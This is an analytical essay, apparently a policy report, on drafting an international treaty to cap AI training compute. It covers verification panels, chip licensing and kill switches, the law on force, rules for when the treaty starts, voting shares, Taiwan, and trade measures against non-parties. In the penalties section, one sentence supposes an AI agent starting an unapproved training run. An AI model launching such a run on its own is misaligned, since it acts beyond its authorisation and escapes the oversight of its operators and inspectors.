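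A compromise would separate finding the facts from deciding the response. Each side could name one member of a three-person panel, and the third would come from a list both governments had approved before any dispute. The panel's finding would stand unless both governments rejected it. If the accused state refused inspectors entry for more than 24 hours, the panel could treat the refusal as evidence against it. None of this can force a nuclear power to obey, but the panel's finding would give other countries a better reason to join sanctions than an accusation from Beijing or Washington would.

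### Halting each other's chips

Parties could also build the penalty into the hardware. Finke mentions proposals under which states would hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt a violator by withholding them. In one design, each chip contains a secure component that stops it from working without a current licence, a short message signed with a secret code. If every chip in the United States and China needed a licence from each government, either government could stop the other country's AI work by not renewing the licences for its chips.

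How quickly the chips stop depends on how long each licence lasts. With weekly licences, 100,000 H100s could do up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the cap, after the other side had decided to halt them. Keeping them below the cap of 10^24 FLOP would require licences that expire after 5.6 hours of work. But with licences that short, a broken cable or a software fault could shut down a country's AI services the same day.

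No country uses such a system. The tamper-resistant parts it needs are probably still years away, and the millions of chips already in data centres lack them. Engineers have proposed adding licences through software updates, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners of hidden chips could decline to update them. Chips made in China would need the same component, which American engineers would want to inspect.

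People already fear that kill switches in chips would be abused. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia said the chip had none and opposed putting kill switches in any chip, partly because hackers could use them. A government with such a switch might use it to win a tariff dispute, or to cripple its enemy's defences on the first day of a war. The United States has more AI computing than China, so it would also have more to lose if chips were shut down.

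A third key would reduce this danger. Suppose the United States, China and a neutral body each issue licences, and a chip needs any two of them. The accused state will always license its own chips, so they stop only if its rival and the neutral body both refuse. Neither superpower could shut down the other's chips on its own, though both would put the neutral body under heavy pressure. The parties could also limit the system to large clusters used for training, leaving out hospitals and banks.

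### The argument over force

Critics of Article XII can cite the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system is far from an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from later building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

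A treaty cannot by itself override the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, because the Charter prevails over other agreements. Parties might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent still holds if the state later objects, and parties can't consent for states that never joined. The 1960 treaty on Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. It let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take action to restore the island's constitutional order, and Turkey relied on it in 1974 when, after a Greek-backed coup, it sent in the troops that are still there.

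The other objection is that a strike could start the war it is meant to prevent. Article XII forbids parties to treat measured protective actions as provocations or to retaliate against them, but a government that had already broken the treaty would be unlikely to keep that promise after missiles destroyed its data centre. The attacker also judges whether its own evidence is credible. The version published with the book makes this riskier, because it presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits, even a run 10 per cent over the cap, aims at superintelligence.

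Scher and colleagues reply that states will do what they think their security requires, whatever a treaty says. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 strikes. Similar agreements leave the threat of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues think stating it makes deterrence clearer and allows a treaty to limit the use of force. They also argue that force must remain available as a last resort against a government that wrongly expects to benefit from superintelligence, since the danger of the technology itself would not deter such a government.

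The argument for authorising force is reasonable for weak states, but the precedents cited for it are all attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. The strikes on Iran also led to inspectors losing access, and a strike on a data centre could destroy every chip after somebody had already taken the model elsewhere. Force would therefore be most useful before a training run ended, when evidence of a breach was weakest. Between the United States and China, a clause authorising force would probably add little to the deterrence their militaries already provide, and could make both less willing to sign. A drafter could leave the clause out and list the peaceful measures in detail.

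### Matching the response to the breach

A penalty deters a breach only if its expected cost exceeds the gain. If a hidden data centre is worth $10 billion to a government and the chance of discovery is 40 per cent, the penalty has to cost more than $25 billion. Imposing the same penalty for a late report would be absurd, and governments that missed the deadline for reporting an incident would start hiding it. The example treaty could therefore respond differently to breaches of its three duties.

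| Breach | Immediate step | Who decides | Penalty | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report a day late | Written explanation within five days | Technical staff | None at first; loss of voting rights if it keeps happening | Full report and a year without delays |
| Successor run without approval | Developer stops the run and seals the model within 24 hours | Inspectors, with appeal to the panel | No new approvals for that developer for 90 days | Two reviewers examine the model, and the developer deletes it if they refuse |
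| Hidden data centre | Inspectors enter within 24 hours and the site loses power | The panel, unless both governments reject its finding | Other parties stop supplying chips and restrict trade | Chips go to a declared site, followed by two years of extra inspections |

Speed alone isn't enough to deal with the unapproved run, because 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP in about ten minutes, before anybody could send a complaint. The response also has to take away what the developer gained, by sealing the model and stopping anyone from building on it. If an AI agent started the run and the company reported it the same day, the inspectors could shorten the 90 days. A company that concealed the run should face the full penalty, so that companies have a reason to report.

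A hidden data centre of 10,000 H100s would pass the cap within days but need months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a panel that took two weeks to decide could still prevent most of the harm if inspectors found the site early. The other parties should keep to the cap while they apply the penalty. If the violator refused to close the site, the other parties would eventually have to choose between tightening sanctions and suspending the cap, which Article 60 would probably allow. The treaty could at least require them to wait for the panel's finding before suspending the cap, so that a false alarm did not end the treaty.

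## Setting who must join and when the treaty starts

Inspectors and panels have authority only over states that have joined the treaty, and even those states have no obligations under it until it enters into force. The example treaty doesn't yet have a rule for when that happens. Without one, the Vienna Convention's default applies, and the treaty starts only once every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. This does little harm when two states negotiate, but when 60 do, any one of them can keep the treaty from starting.

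A minimum participation clause replaces this default with a stated number, share or list of states that must join before the treaty starts. Governments like such clauses because many will accept limits only if enough others do.

### Numbers, shares and lists

The simplest clause starts the treaty after a set number of states, whichever they are, have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, so the convention would start 180 days later, even though neither the United States nor Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, had ratified it. American supporters warned that if the United States had not joined by then, it would have no inspectors and no seat on the executive council. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before the start, and Russia joined that November.

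A treaty that requires only a set number of ratifications can also take effect without any of the states it most needs. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons required 50 ratifications and entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, under a treaty that would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. Iceland and Uruguay could bring that treaty into force without stopping any large training runs.

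A minimum share requirement is meant to keep a treaty from starting without the countries most responsible for the activity it regulates. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent and Russia 17.4 per cent. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 63.9 per cent, but only 46.5 per cent without Russia, so the protocol could not start unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

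The Paris Agreement could start only once at least 55 parties producing at least 55 per cent of world emissions had joined, and it did so less than seven months after opening for signature. This clause probably had little to do with the speed. Each country sets its own target under the agreement, so joining was much less of a burden than joining the Kyoto Protocol.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the last year of negotiations. Several nuclear powers insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected that this clause put pressure on it to join a treaty it had already rejected, and blocked consensus. Other governments then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Of the 44 states, India, Pakistan and North Korea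 have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The test ban has still had some effect. Its signatories pay for a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea announced any nuclear explosions. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

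| Treaty | Condition for starting | Time from opening to start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 states, and at least two years after opening | 4 years 3 months | In force, 193 parties |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | Almost 7 years | In force, but its last emission targets ended in 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, with 55% of world emissions | Under 7 months | In force; the United States left in January 2026 |
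| Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 named states | Not started after 30 years | 178 ratifications by 2025, but only 35 of the 44 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five signatories, at least three of them member states | Not started after two years | 21 signatories, one ratification |

The AI convention has the lowest threshold in the table but has still not met it. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), it then starts on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification arrived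 on 10 January 2027, the convention would start on 1 May.

### The ten-state game

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why some treaties attract only a few members since the 1990s. In a simple example of the problem, each of ten identical states can pay 10 for a measure that gives every state, including those that pay nothing, a benefit of 3. If k states pay, each of them gets 3k − 10 and each of the others gets 3k.

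| States that pay | Each payer gets | Each other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

Suppose that when a state contributes 10 units, every state, including the contributor, receives 3. A state acting alone would lose 7, so it doesn't contribute. Now suppose some states form a group that does whatever is best for its members together. In a group of three, each member would lose 1 by contributing, so none of them do. In a group of four, each member gains 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing and the leaver would get 0, so all four stay. A fifth state wouldn't join, because it would get 5 as a member and already gets 12 outside. Any member of a group of five could also raise its payoff from 5 to 12 by leaving, since the other four would keep contributing.

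Four is therefore the only stable size. The ten states then get 80 in total instead of the 200 they could have had. They may also find it hard to agree on which four should pay, since the other six do much better.

Suppose a clause says the treaty starts only if all ten states join. A state that refuses then stops the whole treaty and gets 0 instead of 20, so each state has a reason to join. But this works only if the other nine would abandon the treaty after a refusal, and they could get 17 each by dropping the clause and going ahead without the holdout. A state that expects them to do so will refuse to join and get 27. Once several states reason this way, membership can fall back towards four.

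Barrett also finds, less obviously, that large benefits make the problem worse. If each payment gave every state 6 instead of 3, two states would be enough to make paying worthwhile, and a third would stay out. The two members would get 2 each, whereas full membership would give every state 50. If the benefit were only 1.2, nine states would have to join before paying made sense, but even full membership would bring each state only 2. Wide membership without penalties or a credible clause may mean that the treaty achieves little, which is close to Downs and colleagues' point about compliance.

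### What changes when the subject is AI

The game resembles cutting pollution, where every state that helps makes the air a little cleaner. Restraint in AI may be more like a dyke, which fails at its lowest point. Suppose each state that holds back still gives up 10, but everyone gets 30 if all ten hold back and nothing if even one doesn't. A lone holdout, which got 27 before, now gets 0, so no state gains by being the only one to stay out. A clause requiring all ten to join before the treaty starts then serves only to protect the others from giving up 10 for nothing.

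MIRI sees superintelligence roughly this way, but a government that expects to win the race and control the result does not, because its rivals' restraint would help it win. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how strict the clause must be.

In either game, a state whose ratification the treaty requires can demand concessions for joining. If the other nine states would each gain 20 and couldn't start without the tenth, it could demand up to 180. Russia did this on a smaller scale with Kyoto. A longer list of required states puts more of them in this position and makes it more likely that the treaty never starts. If each of 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is only about 10 per cent.

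An AI treaty should therefore require participation only from the states whose absence would defeat its purpose. Those states depend on what the treaty obliges its members to do. Five governments could usefully exchange incident reports no matter who else joined, but a training cap that lacked either the United States or China would leave one of the two leading developers free to train above it.

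### Two states, nine states or all of them

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China and add other countries later. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could therefore start without the others, but would have to bring them in fairly soon.

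The hypothetical timetable begins with a joint declaration by the leaders of the two superpowers. Their governments would then give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notice of large training runs. Next they would test inspection methods on each other and negotiate the limits. Meanwhile, other countries could voluntarily disclose information in the same format, so they would already know the procedures when the full treaty opened. The draft's final articles do not specify how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect, though its commentary describes both superpowers as indispensable.

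A coalition of the willing starts with governments that already trust each other. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to making chips. They would build AGI in a joint project and stop training frontier models outside it. China could join later, but the author presumes that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder.

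This membership suits a joint project better than a cap on training compute. The project would keep training larger models and might stay ahead of China, while nine countries that stopped at 10^24 FLOP would soon fall behind. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out of even a joint project could lead to racing or conflict.

The treaty should aim for universal membership but not require it to take effect. If every country joined, companies could not escape the rules by moving, and the rules would have more legitimacy. But even if each of the 193 UN members independently had a 99 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is only about 14 per cent. The Chemical Weapons Convention reached 193 parties because it could take effect with 65 and keep recruiting.

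### A threshold in computing capacity

Kyoto and Paris weighted states by emissions, and an AI treaty could weight them by computing capacity. Of the capacity in large AI clusters that Epoch AI could identify in 2025, about 75 per cent was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere. These shares are accurate enough for testing a clause, although Epoch AI's list covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and the shares have probably changed since.

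| Share needed | Could it start without China? | Could it start without the United States? | Are the two enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Yes, with the United States alone | No | Yes |
| 80% | Yes, if half of the remaining capacity joins | No | Yes |
| 88% | No | No | Yes |
| 95% | No | No | No, half of the remaining capacity must join too |

Even a threshold as high as 80 per cent could thus bind the United States while China stayed out. To make both countries indispensable without giving anyone else a veto, drafters would have to set the threshold above 85 per cent and no higher than 90. That range is narrower than the likely error in the figures. If China really had 10 per cent and the rest of the world 15, an 88 per cent threshold could be met without China.

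The parties would also have to agree on a date for the count and on how to assign data centres to countries. An American company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, could count towards either country's share. Location is the natural choice because the training cap applies to a party's territory, but companies could then change the shares by moving chips.

Shares are also the wrong measure because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, a point Scher and colleagues make in arguing that inspectors must find existing chips. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 15 million H100s, roughly Epoch AI's estimate at the start of 2026. A country with 1 per cent of that has 150,000, which at 50 per cent efficiency would pass the training cap in under four hours. A treaty covering 99 per cent of the world's capacity could still leave such a country outside. It is simpler to require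 the United States and China by name, and to use computing capacity to decide whom to recruit next.

### Countries bound by rules they did not write

A treaty between the two AI superpowers would affect every other country, whether or not it joined. Under the MIRI draft, non-parties may not own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence, and they can become targets of protective actions. A government that joins to avoid this gets little say. The Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, may invite selected parties to its discussions. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the Council may ignore them. The Council's own amendments take effect for all parties once both members agree.

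A Brazilian laboratory, for example, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector for a run of 10^23 FLOP, while no Brazilian would have to approve runs in California or Shenzhen. Brazil could not train a model above 10^24 FLOP, although American and Chinese companies could keep using models of that size they had already trained. India has objected for decades to a similar division in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to others.

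Scher and colleagues expect to enlarge the council, and only its members would have to fund the regular budget. Their argument that a small council can act quickly is strongest for an urgent cut in the cap and weaker for amendments that change what other countries have promised. Under the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, every party must accept an amendment, which protects small states but could delay a change for years.

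The version of the MIRI draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* goes much further towards equality. Its Article III gives every party one vote in a conference that sets overall policy and adopts the budget. Five of the 15 council seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects the other ten for two-year terms, taking geography into account. The permanent five have no veto, so eight elected members could outvote all of them. The guaranteed seats reflect the politics of 1945 more than the politics of AI. Russia and France would always sit on the council, while Japan and the Netherlands, which are essential to chipmaking, would have to win elections.

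Voting shares offer something in between. In the Forethought plan, votes follow equity in the project:

- the United States holds 52 per cent
- the other eight founders hold 15 per cent together
- countries that stop training frontier models, whether or not they join, receive 10 per cent, half of it in equal parts and half by population
- other members can buy the remaining 23 per cent

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

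Countries outside the founding group would get very little from this. The founders together hold 67 per cent, just over two thirds, and everyone else holds 33 per cent, just too little to block a decision. Companies may buy equity but not vote, and it is unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. If it doesn't, and companies buy all the equity on sale, the American share of the votes rises to 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent. The plan's draft treaty text omits the second condition, the founders' agreement, so Washington could then make even major decisions by itself.

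Forethought concedes that the plan's founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept anything much more equal. The plan is meant to be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. This idea comes from Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. An American company began with 61 per cent of Intelsat's votes, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent. A country that controlled the first AGI might be much less willing to give up its majority.

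For a treaty with both superpowers, a drafter might want the United States, China and the other parties voting together each to be able to block a change. Requiring 70 per cent of the votes to pass a change would achieve this if the United States and China had 31 per cent each and the others shared 38. A two-thirds requirement would not, because each of the three would need more than a third of the votes to block. Under the 70 per cent rule, the United States and China together would need another 8 points to pass a change, or about a fifth of the others' votes. Raising the requirement to 81 per cent would mean they needed half.

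### The European Union and companies

The European Union can join treaties in areas where its members have given it powers, but national security remains the responsibility of each member. If the EU ratified the example treaty, its ratification could cover commercial laboratories in 27 countries but leave out a French military data centre, so France would have to ratify as well.

Drafters then have to avoid counting the same countries twice. The Paris Agreement does not count the EU's ratification in addition to those of its members, and lets the EU cast its members' votes only if they don't vote themselves. The AI convention can undercount countries instead. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none appears in Overheid.nl's list of signatories, because the EU acted for them. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five needed for the convention to start, but not as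 one of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states.

Companies cannot be parties to an ordinary treaty, even though some control more computing capacity than most states. They could still take part as companies did in Intelsat, where governments signed the main agreement and the telecommunications companies they chose signed a second one covering investment and operations. AI companies could similarly sign an agreement with the inspectors about access to their data centres, while their governments remained responsible for any breach. Forethought would admit companies worth over $1 trillion as members, with a share of the profits but no votes. Withholding votes seems sensible, since a company with a vote could help loosen the limits on itself, and its government might effectively vote twice.

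### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member, and China claims it as part of its territory. If the treaty treated Taiwan as a state, Beijing would almost certainly refuse to join. If the treaty treated Chinese ratification as covering Taiwan, inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter factories that Beijing doesn't control. Leaving Taiwan out would be no better, because the MIRI draft bars non-parties from operating the most important chip factories. Read literally, that rule would close the Taiwanese factories that supply almost everyone.

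For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues would follow the nuclear precedent. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. This arrangement doesn't require China or the IAEA to recognise Taiwan as a state. It is also backed by American pressure, which helped end a secret nuclear weapons programme on the island in 1988. Chip inspections might need Chinese participation too, because Beijing would be unlikely to trust Washington to count the chips leaving Taiwan.

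Trade law offers a precedent for fuller membership. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any "separate customs territory" that controls its own external trade, and Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, weeks after China. An AI treaty could similarly admit any territory that licenses its own chip exports. China may object more strongly to Taiwan joining a security treaty, where membership looks more like statehood. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of its proposed founding group to make China more likely to take part, but would let Taiwan join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the WTO.

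For the example treaty, Beijing would probably object less to the nuclear model. The text should also give a territory under such an arrangement the same access to chips and equipment as a party. Otherwise Taiwan would accept the inspections and still face the penalties for staying out.

### Reservations and opt-outs

A state can sometimes join a treaty without accepting all of it, by making a reservation when it signs or ratifies. A reservation is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they defeat its object and purpose. A state that accepts another's reservation can also rely on it in dealings between the two. For example, if China exempted its military data centres from the training cap and the United States accepted this, the United States could exempt its own military centres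 in its dealings with China.

Allowing reservations can bring in hesitant states, but reservations to the cap would remove what the other parties joined to get. Neither the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty nor the Chemical Weapons Convention allows reservations to its articles. Yet the US Congress passed a law that allows the President to refuse a chemical weapons inspection that may threaten national security. Other governments needn't accept this exception as valid, but a refusal would still keep inspectors out. Each party to an AI treaty should therefore have to show the others, before the treaty starts, the laws it has passed to carry out the treaty.

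The Council of Europe's AI convention allows only one reservation, for federal states whose constitutions limit what the central government can impose on their regions. The convention's scope gives states more flexibility. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the negotiating setting affected how the convention covers public authorities and private actors. China was not part of the talks, which according to the Council of Europe included its 46 members, 11 other states and the EU.

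Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare which it will do, but can change the declaration at any time. Overheid.nl lists three declarations so far. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Two parties could therefore comply fully while treating the same company differently.

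The convention also does not cover national defence, or research on systems that are not yet available for use unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. These exceptions may be tolerable in a human rights treaty, but in the example treaty they would exempt most of what the training cap and the approval duty are meant to control. Both apply before a model is released, and a secret training run would probably take place at a military site.

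The United States and China could not easily both become parties to this convention. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. China took no part in drafting it, so it can join only by invitation after the convention takes effect, and any existing party could block the invitation.

### A starting clause for the example treaty

The three duties need different members, so they can start at different times:

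1. The reporting duty starts 30 days after any five states have ratified.
2. The training cap and the approval duty start 30 days after the United States and China have both ratified, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined, and inspections have begun at Taiwan's chip factories.
3. If any condition in paragraph 2 other than ratification by the United States and China remains unmet after 12 months, the states that have ratified may waive it by a two-thirds vote.
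4. The European Union may join, but its ratification does not count in addition to those of its members.
5. No state may make a reservation to the training cap or the approval duty.

Paragraph 3 prevents a smaller state from holding up the treaty the way any of the 44 can hold up the test ban. But South Korea, for example, could then wait like the holdout that collects 27 in the game, guessing that the others would go ahead without it. The waiver therefore makes sense only if such a state loses something by staying out, such as easy access to chips. There is no waiver for the United States or China because each would rightly disbelieve a threat to apply the cap without it.

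## Dealing with states that stay out

A country that hasn't joined the treaty may still train a model of any size after the training cap takes effect. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent, so the cap wouldn't legally bind that country even if every other government accepted it.

The main way around this rule is a binding order from the UN Security Council. In 2004 the Council ordered all states, whether or not they had joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep those weapons away from non-state groups. It could issue a similar order on large training runs if no permanent member vetoed it. A non-party can also accept a single duty in writing, such as letting inspectors into one data centre. A treaty rule can become customary law, but that normally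 takes widespread practice, which is unlikely for a figure like 10^24 FLOP that the parties expect to keep changing.

Parties have more freedom over their own conduct, including what they sell to outsiders, buy from them and share with them. According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), rules on such dealings give states a reason to join and stop outsiders from benefiting from other countries' restraint without restraining themselves. Threatening outsiders with force is legally riskier. Article 52 of the Convention, reprinted by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states, voids a treaty brought about by an unlawful threat or use of force. A government that joined to avoid an airstrike could later argue that it was never bound.

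Trade bans may also break WTO rules, which generally forbid export bans and require members to treat each other's goods alike, with exceptions for purposes such as health and national security. China complained to the WTO about American export controls on chips in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not for the WTO to judge.

### How the ozone treaty drew in reluctant states

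The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success in bringing outsiders into a treaty. It phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers put CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronics. A country outside the treaty could have attracted these manufacturers and sold their products to everyone else.

To prevent this, the protocol barred parties from buying the main CFCs from non-parties starting in January 1990, and from selling to them starting in January 1993. It later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but their experts reported in 1993 that detecting the traces would cost far more than it was worth. The current text, the UN Environment Programme's *Article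 4*, lets parties trade with a non-party that reports its data if they find that it fully observes the protocol's limits.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund to cover these countries' added costs. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China if they joined.

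OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that Mexico joined early but very few other developing countries did so before 1990, although the trade bans were already in the text. India and China, with almost 40 per cent of the world's people, made clear that they would join only if they received enough money, and they joined after the parties agreed on the fund.

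South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. It was making more CFCs each year and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets, partly through a possible ban on goods made with CFCs. The parties abandoned that ban as impractical in 1993. By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, and the 24 countries still outside had only about 120 million people between them. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effect of the bans from that of the money.

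### Why a trade ban can tip a state into joining

The ten-state game from the previous section can show how the two worked together. Each state that cuts back loses 10 and gives every state 3, so a state is better off by 7 if it stays out. Suppose that trade between any two states is worth 2 to each of them, but that parties and non-parties don't trade with each other. If k of the other nine states have joined, the tenth gets 3(k + 1) − 10 + 2k by joining and 3k + 2(9 − k) by staying out. Joining is better by 4k − 25, which is positive once k reaches 7.

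| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 |
| 6 | 23 | 24 |
| 7 | 28 | 25 |
| 9 | 38 | 27 |

Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that sanctions on outsiders can turn the decision to join a treaty into something like a coordination problem, where no state wants to join first but none wants to leave once all have joined. The emissions cuts themselves remain a prisoner's dilemma.

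Five members could get past the tipping point by paying the sixth state a little over 5 and the seventh a little over 1. The last three would then join without payment. This is roughly the OECD's account of the ozone treaty, in which the fund secured India and China and the trade bans then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else. A threshold for starting the treaty can also get states past the tipping point, because if the duties and the ban begin only when eight states have joined, no state risks being alone. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a threshold may sustain full cooperation without anyone restricting trade.

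A trade ban must hurt the outside state enough to make joining worthwhile. If trade with each country is worth only 0.5, a state never gains by joining, even when all nine others have joined. The threat must also be credible, since each member loses 2 for every country it stops trading with. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that the ozone threat was credible because carrying it out would also have kept production from moving to non-parties. It adds that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries with different interests and finds that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the groups differ.

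### What made ozone easier

CFCs turned out to have cheap substitutes. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years, and some electronics companies saved money by switching. Barrett notes that the companies making the harmful chemicals were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. There were few large producers to persuade. For most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs, according to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* acknowledges some doubt about how much the protocol itself sped up the cuts.

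The ozone layer could also survive some delay and cheating. China's use of the main chemicals rose by 95 per cent between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled, both within the rules. Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. None of this ruined the treaty, because the damage depended on the world's total emissions. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single project outside the treaty could cause a catastrophe, so an AI treaty could not give late joiners ten years to keep scaling up. It would also have no cheap substitute to offer a company that wants to build a more capable model.

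### Chemical weapons and nuclear power

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-parties according to how dangerous a chemical is. Parties may not sell them nerve agents. Since 2000 the convention has also banned trade with non-parties in thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Phosgene, which industry uses in large amounts, may go to a non-party whose government certifies its peaceful use. The American chemical industry supported the convention partly because it expected to lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it.

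Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have still not become parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt has long linked its position to Israel's nuclear weapons, and access to a few industrial chemicals matters little next to that concern. A trade ban works best on a state that stays out to save money, and is much less effective when the state fears a neighbour.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies more on promised benefits. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they received a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

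Many developing countries complain that the nuclear powers and their allies have not kept their promises under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their controls, which made some technology harder for treaty members to buy. In 2008 the same group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from its main restriction on nuclear trade. The five recognised nuclear powers also still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

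The complaint is partly fair. Exporters supplied reactors and training to many members, and South Korea now exports reactors itself. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But the treaty set no quantities or dates for either promise, so neither side can show conclusively whether the other has done enough. The exemption for India is harder to defend, because it gave a state outside the treaty much of what members had received for giving up the bomb.

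### Denying chips to non-parties

The MIRI draft restricts chip sales to non-parties, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade in CFCs. Parties would apply a "presumption of denial" to sales of AI chips and the equipment for making them. They would also need authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which covers many of the processors in phones and computers. Non-parties could still rent AI chips in a party's data centres under supervision, though Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could end this too if necessary.

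The draft's ban on non-parties owning potentially dangerous AI chips is legally doubtful because of the third-state rule. Parties can refuse to sell chips to a country that stays out, but they can't make it illegal for that country to keep the chips it has or build its own.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition can succeed without universal membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and online access to the chips. This is the team's reply to the common objection that a country that never joined could still build superintelligence. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and on three companies that dominate high-speed memory. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, an outsider would find it nearly impossible to reproduce this chain, and the chips it already had would gradually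 wear out.

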